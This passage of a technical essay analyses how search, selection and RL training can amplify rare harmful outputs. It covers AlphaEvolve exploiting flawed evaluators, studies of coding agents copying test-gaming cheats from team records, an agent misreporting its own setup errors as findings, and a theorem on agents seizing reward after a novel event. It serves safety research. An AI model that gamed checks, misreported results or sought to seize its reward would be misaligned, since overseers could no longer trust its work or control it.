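The program can also do the searching. The lock with ten dials that clicks only when every digit is right took ten billion guesses. If a computer can test the codes, the model needs only one call to write a short loop that tries them all. At a million codes a second, the loop finishes in under three hours. A rarity claim based only on the number of model calls omits this computation.

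The idea that a search finds only what the model would have output anyway therefore applies at most to the program, since the model may have been unable to predict the program's results.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a search program from Google DeepMind, rewrites its prompts and runs the code the model writes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most of the problems require finding an object, such as a function or a set of points, that scores as well as possible on a numerical measure.

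A run starts with a few simple programs. The scaffold puts some of the better-scoring programs into a prompt, with any advice from the user, and the model writes modified versions. An evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs each new program for a fixed time and scores the result. The best new programs go into later prompts.

When the goal was only to find a good object, the researchers used a method they call search mode. Each program was a search routine that had perhaps 100 seconds to find the best object it could, starting from the best one found so far. One slow model call could thus start a fast computation that tried millions of candidates. Runs often ended with a chain of specialised routines, in which early ones searched broadly and later ones made fine adjustments.

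In one problem, the goal is to find a function whose autocorrelation, a certain combination of the function with itself, is as close as possible to a flat block. A perfect match would score 1. A quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record from 0.889 to 0.896, and other mathematicians then reached 0.902 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a function in the direction that improves its score. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also arrived at gradient-based methods and eventually reached 0.961. The model never had to write out the heights of the final function's 50,000 steps.

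AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems, improved on several and fell short on others.

| Problem | Better direction | Best result from other work | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Flat-block autocorrelation | Higher | 0.9016 | 0.961 |
| Peak size of an autocorrelation | Lower | 1.5099 | 1.5032 |
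| Small sets whose differences cover 1 to n | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| An uncertainty principle for functions | Lower | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | Higher | 1.5675 (exact) | about 1.533 |

Some of these results depended on what people added to the prompt. AlphaEvolve did not beat the record for difference sets until the researchers gave it code for a known construction. On the Hardy–Littlewood problem, it reached 1.508 without hints and about 1.533 with them.

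A hint could help even if it contained no method. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points. For every point in the plane, such a set must include all the other points of some line through it. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then repeated the experiment and told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later matched the full amount. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million. The paper describes one experiment with each prompt, so chance may have contributed, but the improvement was large.

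AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model samples, whereas FunSearch, an earlier program of the same kind, used millions. AlphaEvolve's prompts include more context and feedback than FunSearch's, which contained only previous solutions. But AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and evolves longer programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. A run of a few thousand calls also doesn't mean that the winning program had a probability of one in a few thousand at the start. The expected number of samples is 1/p only when sampling repeatedly from one distribution, and here the distribution changed throughout the run.

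The same process also exposed errors in the evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues first tried to find a function with a strong autocorrelation, using scoring code that approximated the necessary integrals. They let the model suggest any function. Every search eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and received an impossibly high score. For example, code that checks a function at a limited number of points can miss a tall spike between them.

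The researchers saw similar exploits when their code checked a condition, such as whether a function was positive, only at selected points. They write that they would allow only step functions with fixed step widths if they tried the first problem again. For the uncertainty principle, they compared a fast checker that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions.

Nobody asked for false solutions in these runs, but they scored well, and the scaffold builds its prompts from whatever scores well. Later calls can therefore start from a program that exploits the checker and improve the exploit. A test of the first prompt would not cover those calls.

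### Cheating in teams of agents

Teams of agents can pass rule-breaking along in much the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid set the design, sample sizes and main analyses in advance.

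Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its test file, so every correct solution failed a test. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer in the test file. In teams, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, which marked code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise.

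Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. This comparison could exaggerate the effect, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat anyway. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the records and changed one feature at a time.

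| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| The task and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One accepted cheat in the team record | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat from a record in which an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |
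| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from different experiments, some with different problems, so small gaps between them mean little, but some gaps are large. A single sentence about how acceptance worked, which didn't describe or permit any cheat, raised cheating from a few percent to almost half.

Vaid offers two explanations. The agents may take the accepted label as permission, which would explain the effect of that sentence and the audit note. The record may also show them how to cheat, which would explain why many did so even after the reviewer had rejected the cheat. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so the agents weren't just pasting in what they had read.

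Agents were also more likely to copy cheats written by other agents (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). A developer who tests a model with handwritten examples of bad behaviour could therefore underestimate the effect of examples that agents produce in a real run.

A low rate of cheating by individual agents can lead to a high rate in a team. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 6% chance of cheating in the first round, the rate with an empty record. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.94¹⁶, or about 63%. When the record lacked the sentence about acceptance, 68 of 84 agents (81%) copied an accepted cheat. If every agent sees its teammates' accepted work, about half of all agents (0.63 × 0.81) would cheat in the second round. This estimate is rough because agents working on the same problem aren't independent, but testing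 the agents one at a time would have suggested 6%.

Cheating also spread without any accepted labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. In networks without warnings, the share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest did so 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

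The effect largely depended on the text that remained in view, which makes sense because the weights never changed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

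Models also differed. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9% with none, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in the record it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on its cheating rate in that setting is about 3.6%. This is good evidence that training can make a model resistant to this kind of context. It is weaker evidence about other contexts, and Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

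Vaid's results show that a few lines in a file can raise the probability of the same model breaking the same rule from a few percent to over 90%. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary use.

### Agents that keep to familiar ideas

New prompts help only as far as the model can use them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

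Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of these tests in which six models tried 11 tasks, with one attempt per task and no human help. The models had about the same background information as a new employee. They did best on well-defined work such as coding, and worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting results.

Agents may also store the wrong lesson. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their token limits too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a longer project, later prompts could include that false finding, and further experiments might build on it.

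One attempt per task is a weak test of what a search can reach. AlphaEvolve made thousands of calls and had an evaluator that could score each result, while an idea for a research project has no comparable test. But other Epoch projects gave agents more opportunity to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new way of training models and compared the results with a method from a paper that the agents' models had never seen. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best attempts achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they repeatedly played a complex board game.

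In the exploit example, a stored attempt could raise the next call's probability to 0.2, but it could also leave the probability unchanged or even reduce it. The AI company Prime Intellect found that agents struggled to come up with new ideas for training a model faster, and suggested that the agents might have focused too much on existing proposals, which it withheld in its next experiment.

Georgiev and colleagues describe similar behaviour in AlphaEvolve, which tends to keep the gist of any advice it receives. On the Hardy–Littlewood problem, its improved answers were mostly variations on the hints. On a conjecture about the roots of polynomials, it kept proposing known types of example even though the researchers tried penalising them. It found no counterexample, but one may not exist.

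A search can get stuck when its record is misleading. Suppose that on 1% of calls in the exploit example, the model writes a plausible dead end that the evaluator wrongly accepts as a partial exploit, and that the model never finds the full exploit with the dead end in its prompt. Dead ends are then ten times as common as real partial exploits, so about ten runs in eleven get stuck. But if the program clears its record whenever a stored attempt has led to no progress for 20 calls, it finds the full exploit after about 1,200 calls on average, only a fifth more than in the original example. Using a mix of models may also help. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also called weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models suggested different approaches.

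The Epoch results are good evidence that current agents are limited in open-ended research. Those limits would also hold back an agent whose harmful plan required a new idea, but they offer much less protection against harm that requires none. The cheats in Vaid's experiments were a few lines of ordinary code, and the agents started writing them once the record made such code look acceptable.

A probability measured on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't apply to the prompts that a search creates. It could be too low by a factor of 200,000, as in the exploit example, or too high if the record keeps leading the model to repeat a failed approach. Developers can get a better estimate by saving prompts from complete runs and sampling from the model again on those prompts. Even then, a new tool, a different teammate or one more line in the record can produce prompts that the saved runs didn't contain.

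## How far selection can raise the probability of a harmful output

Suppose a developer knows the probability p of a harmful output on the prompt the model actually receives. The bounded-selection claim is that a search can multiply p by at most a known amplification factor, however its evaluator scores outputs. This claim has a short proof for best-of-n, which draws n complete answers and returns the one with the highest score.

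### The limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of its n samples is that output. Each sample is that output with probability p, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Best-of-n therefore returns that output with probability at most np. The proof doesn't depend on the evaluator, so the limit holds even if the evaluator always prefers harm. The limit also applies to a set of harmful outputs if p is their combined probability.

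With p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1,000, the limit is one in a thousand per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, there could be up to ten harmful outputs on average, compared with 0.01 without selection. If the evaluator favours the harmful output, at least one harmful output is almost certain over those decisions.

How close an output gets to the limit depends on its score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-n returns an output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ if no two outputs have the same score. F is the chance that a sample scores no higher than the output, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower, so F − G = p. Factoring gives

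Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹)

The second bracket has n terms, none larger than 1, so the probability is again at most np. For a very rare output, F and G are nearly equal, so the amplification factor is about nFⁿ⁻¹. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same formula.

| Share of samples that score higher | Amplification, n = 10 | Amplification, n = 1,000 |
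|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 368 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 3.9 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.02 | almost 0 |

If 1% of samples score higher than a given output, best-of-1,000 selection makes that output about 23 times rarer. The same search can therefore suppress one kind of harmful output and make another hundreds of times more likely, depending on where the evaluator ranks them.

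A developer can estimate the factor by which selection changes a particular answer's probability without access to the model's probabilities. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that this factor depends only on the answer's rank. The developer only needs to draw fresh samples and count how many score lower than the answer, which is possible through a commercial interface that returns only text.

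### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which sets the amplification factor directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. An AI asked to reduce cancer rates, for example, could do so by increasing some other fatal illness. A quantilizer would be less likely than an optimiser to choose this plan, because people hardly ever act that way.

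Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and let C(a) be its hidden harm, which is never negative. The quantilizer drops every action below the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. It therefore chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is at most the sum of D(a)C(a)/q over all actions, which equals c/q, where c is the expected harm of acting from the base distribution. Picking from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times.

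Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with such a guarantee. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely, and all of the hidden cost lies in that action, the expected cost is tc. A strategy that guarantees an expected cost of at most c/q therefore cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely. Within that limit, a strategy gets the highest expected utility by making the best actions 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest.

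A program can approximately quantilize a language model by drawing N answers and returning one at random from the best qN. On average, Np of the answers are the harmful output, and the program returns each with probability at most 1/(qN), so the probability of returning the harmful output is again at most p/q. Picking at random from the best 100 of 100,000 answers has the same limit as best-of-1,000 but requires drawing a hundred times as many answers.

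*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when a quantilizer has the best guarantee. It splits the true value of an action into an explicit part, which the developer wrote down, and a hidden part. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, in which the hidden part lowers the true value by at most k on average.

| What the hidden part can do | Strategy with the best guarantee | Largest expected hidden loss |
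|---|---|---|
| Do unlimited harm, but no good | Quantilizer | k/q |
| Do harm of at most c, and unlimited good | Optimiser or imitator | c for the optimiser, k for the imitator |
| Do unlimited harm and unlimited good | Imitator | k |

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If common actions do a lot of unrecorded good, the average loss across the demonstrations can be acceptable even though some rare action is terrible, and the quantilizer may select it. With k = 1 and q = 0.01, the largest expected loss is 100 if there are no hidden benefits, and 199 if an action can do up to 1 unit of hidden good.

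Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In Video Pinball, for example, a trained agent scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks when Carey measured what the designer actually wanted. The 1% quantilizer did much better than plain imitation on a hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Video Pinball and on a task of driving a car out of a valley. Video Pinball was the only task where the theory guaranteed anything. A shortage of data may explain the worse result there, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded games is only about four games.

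One objection is that a quantilizer amounts to an optimiser restricted to log₂(1/q) bits of strategy, so quantilizing doesn't make an AI safe if limiting its output to a few bits doesn't. Take a fixed pseudorandom list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one entry in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so an optimiser can match the quantilizer by giving the position of a good entry, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits (ten for q = 0.001). Conversely, suppose the base distribution favours short descriptions, so that every strategy with an m-bit description has probability of at least about 2⁻ᵐ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᵐ will then do about as well as the best of those strategies.

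The equivalence concerns the two agents' scores and doesn't change the cost bound. Choosing the best of 1/q randomly drawn strategies is best-of-n, which also makes a harmful strategy at most 1/q times as likely. But the converse half of the equivalence does identify a weakness. A short program that seizes control of its own reward may be absent from a distribution of ordinary human actions but have substantial probability in one that favours short programs. The value of the bound c/q therefore depends on which kind of distribution the proposer has learned.

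### Selecting at every step

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Stepwise search has a similar problem, because its amplification factors multiply. Suppose a search draws k candidates for each of d steps and keeps the best one each time. By the best-of-n argument, each step of a given sequence becomes at most k times as likely, given the steps before it, so the whole sequence becomes at most kᵈ times as likely.

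With k = 4 and d = 10, the limit with 40 draws is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The table shows other ways to use 40 draws on the same answer.

| Steps | Candidates per step | Highest possible amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole answers) | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 5 | 8 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

The number of draws therefore understates how much selection can raise the probability of a harmful output, and the number of tokens understates it further. Choosing among four candidates at each of ten steps generates no more text than sampling four whole answers, and picking the best of four whole answers can raise the probability by at most a factor of 4.

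Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, each with probability 1/4, so the plan's total probability is again about one in a million. A stepwise search samples four candidates for each step, and its evaluator ranks the plan's next step highest whenever it appears. The four candidates include that step 68.4% of the time, so the search completes the plan with probability 0.684¹⁰, or about 2.2%. Over 10,000 decisions, it completes the plan about 220 times, compared with at most ten for best-of-1,000, and it generates 1/250 as much text.

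The true amplification here is about 23,000, well below the limit, because no step's probability can rise above 1. The factor is much smaller for the earlier path with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 10⁻¹⁰, which becomes only about ten times as likely with four candidates per step. To use these smaller factors in a safety argument, however, a developer would need to know how the improbability is distributed across the steps and what the evaluator prefers. The general limit requires neither, but it soon becomes too large to be useful. After 20 steps with four candidates each, it is about 10¹², which would allow even an outcome that started at 10⁻¹² to become certain.

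Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the limit from multiplying with each step. A quantilizer that picks from the top quarter of complete ten-step plans can raise the probability of a harmful plan by a factor of at most 4, while for one that picks from the top quarter at each step, the limit is about a million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops the whole-plan version for problems with a finite number of states. The quantilizer there chooses a policy, which is a rule for how to act in every state.

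In practice, stepwise selection also seems to need fewer samples. Beirami and colleagues say that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and drift from the original model with an n about ten times smaller.

Repeated training on selected outputs can multiply the effect of selection. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 2 was fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs. If a model learned to reproduce the winners of best-of-10 exactly, each harmful output could become up to ten times as likely in a single sample. Three such rounds would raise the limit to 1,000. Using best-of-1,000 on the final model would raise it to a million relative to the original model, though the final search would account for only a factor of 1,000.

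### Evaluator errors at large n

With whole answers, as with single steps, evaluator errors can outweigh the benefit of drawing more candidates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off for best-of-n by measuring how much true reward the search loses compared with an ideal answerer. Their measure of coverage, C, is the average amplification factor needed to turn the proposer into the ideal answerer. If the ideal answerer picks from good answers that together make up one in a thousand of the proposer's samples, C is 1,000. A larger C therefore means worse coverage of the good answers.

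The evaluator's error, ε, is the square root of its average squared mistake on the proposer's ordinary samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n loses at most about C/n + ε√n on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The table uses C = 1,000 and ε = 0.001.

| Samples | Possible loss from too few samples | Possible loss from evaluator errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
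| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1 |

The error term grows because an average can hide large mistakes on rare answers. Suppose the evaluator scores every answer correctly except one in n, which it overrates by ε√n. Its average squared error is still ε², but n samples will usually include one of the overrated answers, and best-of-n will pick it. At a million samples, an evaluator with a root-mean-square error of 0.001 could give a perfect score to a worthless answer. As a search draws more samples, the evaluator has to be accurate on rarer answers.

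Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any sufficiently large n, best-of-n loses about ε√n in some cases even though coverage is good. In the worst case, any search method loses at least about a quarter of ε√C, which is 0.008 in this example. Best-of-n can come close to that rate if no single answer needs a large amplification factor and the developer chooses n well. In general it does worse, losing around 0.1 here even at the best n.

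Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It returns answers that score above a threshold and amplifies each answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds that threshold. A setting β keeps the amplification factor below about 1/β, however many samples the program draws. With β tuned to the example, the expected loss falls to about 0.03, but the amplification limit is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for the best-performing best-of-n search. The method therefore improves the average result but does not reduce the maximum amplification of a particular harmful output. A developer can lower that maximum by raising β, but the answers will be worse.

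Experiments on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, show the predicted decline. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while their method didn't lose accuracy. Schweisthal and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with three models, using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems. The evaluator's score for the chosen answer kept rising as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the score would have missed the decline.

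### Limits on average drift

Reinforcement learning selects by changing the model's probabilities. Developers commonly limit this change with a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the amplification factor over the trained model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Because KL is an average, it can be low even when the factor for one output is very large.

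Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a KL divergence from the proposer of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact, but the true divergence can be much lower. With two equally likely answers, it never exceeds 0.69 nats. Best-of-1,000 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most 0.1%. A trained model with a divergence of 5.9 nats from the proposer could produce that output 48% of the time if it kept the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same.

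A limit on KL divergence from the base model guarantees that any output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, since a single exception would make the KL infinite. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that some alternatives lack this property. If the limit is on total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves, training can move all the probability the limit allows to the highest-reward action, even when the base model would never take it.

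The guarantee protects people only if the base model gives bad actions little or no probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that we can't rely on an imitation of trustworthy people to do this. An imitator has to give some probability to possibilities that its data haven't ruled out. Suppose it gives 99.9% weight to the hypothesis that its demonstrators always act normally, and 0.1% to the hypothesis that they act normally until the first power cut and then disable the alarms. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour before a power cut, so a billion observations from before one leave their weights unchanged. When the first power cut comes, the imitator gives disabling the alarms a probability of 0.1%, even if no demonstrator would ever do it.

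An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator and still be far from the demonstrators. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two points near a third point are near each other. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action, while the imitator and the trained agent both take it 1% of the time. The agent's KL from the imitator is zero, and the demonstrators' KL from the imitator is about 0.01 nats. But the agent's KL from the demonstrators is infinite, because it takes an action that they never take.

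### Novel situations

Cohen and colleagues' first theorem shows that a KL limit may barely constrain an agent in a situation that has never come up before. They study an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the demonstrators. A program b bits long starts with weight 2⁻ᵇ, so simpler hypotheses start with more.

The proof goes as follows:

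1. Choose an event that has never happened, such as the first power cut.
2. For each program that predicts the demonstrators, write a variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues nearly the highest reward available.
3. The variant needs at most Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the search for a high-reward policy, so its starting weight is at least 2⁻ᐞ times the original's.
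4. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data haven't changed this ratio.
5. Adding up the variants, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least 2⁻ᐞ of its probability when the event happens.

An agent that switches to this policy has an amplification factor of at most 2^Δ, so the KL is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. (The theorem as printed has a somewhat looser limit.) More training data can affect this bound only by using up simple events, so that later ones have longer descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. A clock reaching a round number such as a trillion is a new event with a very short description. The agent can imitate people until such an event and use its KL allowance afterwards.

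Suppose the extra code takes 5,000 bits, about 600 characters of text. The imitator then gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁵, so repeated sampling would never find it. Yet the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 3,500 nats. If training allows an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the total allowed reaches that amount after 350,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token.

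The theorem shows that a KL limit permits such a policy, not that training would find it. The claim that the policy is dangerous also assumes that near-maximal reward is bad, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal.

### The Mixtral experiment

To see whether a real model would behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's base model. The agent earned more reward when a small classifier rated the student's reply as more positive. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and they capped the agent's total KL at 10 or 20 nats.

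An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the transcript showed repeated silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewarded turns into the conversation. When allowed 10 nats, it used almost all of them moving towards silence and succeeded only part of the time.

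In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, the base model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time, and the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total KL the same, which halved the average KL per token, the 10-nat agent produced empty turns about as often as before and the 20-nat agent produced them more often.

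An agent can always exhibit a behaviour while staying within 10 nats of its base model only if the base model gives that behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they infer that Mixtral gives silence more probability than its data justify. But they guessed at this frequency without checking the data, and web text may well contain many transcripts with blank entries.

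The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It shows that training can steer a base model into silence, a simple and unhelpful pattern, with only a small KL divergence from the base model. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward-seeking, however, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking plans are simple enough for an imitator to give them much probability.

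### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the base model. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help.

| Hypothesis | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
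| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| Third | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | – |
| Ordinary imitator, equal weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the true description of the demonstrators is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. An agent within b nats of this imitator is therefore also within b nats of the demonstrators, and gives zero probability to anything they would never do. Similarly, best-of-n sampling from the cautious imitator could make an action at most n times as likely as it is for the demonstrators, whereas the usual limit is relative only to the model's estimate of that likelihood.

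The set of plausible hypotheses must include the truth. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it does so at every step if the threshold for plausibility is below δ times the truth's starting weight. A lower threshold keeps more hypotheses, which causes more disagreement and more requests for help. The requests still become rarer over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

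Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic problem. An ensemble of trained models could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this substitute when a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might omit the same possibility. The method would also prevent useful actions that no person would take, such as AlphaGo's best moves.

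### From ideal imitators to trained networks

The problem doesn't depend on ideal Bayesian reasoning. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the KL from any learner to the demonstrator is infinite on questions missing from the training data. Suppose a question has two correct answers and the demonstrator always gives the same one. A learner that has never seen the demonstrator's answer must give some probability to at least one of the two, and it may be the one the demonstrator never gives, in which case the KL is infinite. Both answers are harmless in this example, so an infinite KL doesn't by itself indicate danger.

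*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how to control the KL divergence from learner to teacher. It finds that a learner has a statistical advantage when it sees the teacher's full probabilities instead of only its actions. A teacher that is another model can provide these probabilities, but human demonstrators provide only actions. The analysis assumes that the divergence is finite, which excludes learners that take actions the teacher never takes.

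Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, change the agent's beliefs about reward instead. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose and little to gain from an untried scheme. If the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. They prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a simple, checkable kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. This addresses the weakness in Cohen and colleagues' first theorem, where the agent waits for a simple new event and then exploits it. Like the result for the cautious imitator, this one concerns an idealised agent.

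Trained networks resemble ideal imitators in some ways. Their training minimises the same kind of prediction error, and softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. Cohen and colleagues also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If he is right, better networks might come closer to the theorem's conditions.

The variants in the proof, however, can search through policies for as long as they need, while a network does a fixed amount of computation per token. The network may be unable to represent a near-optimal plan for seizing its reward, and then the lower limit of 2⁻ᐞ on that plan's probability doesn't apply. It can easily represent simpler behaviour, such as staying silent, copying the previous turn or repeating a cheat that has already passed a test. The theorem is therefore better evidence about simple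 bad behaviour than about elaborate plans, at least for models that answer without reasoning at length first. Models that do reason at length can do far more computation on a plan before acting, which brings them closer to the ideal imitator in computing power.
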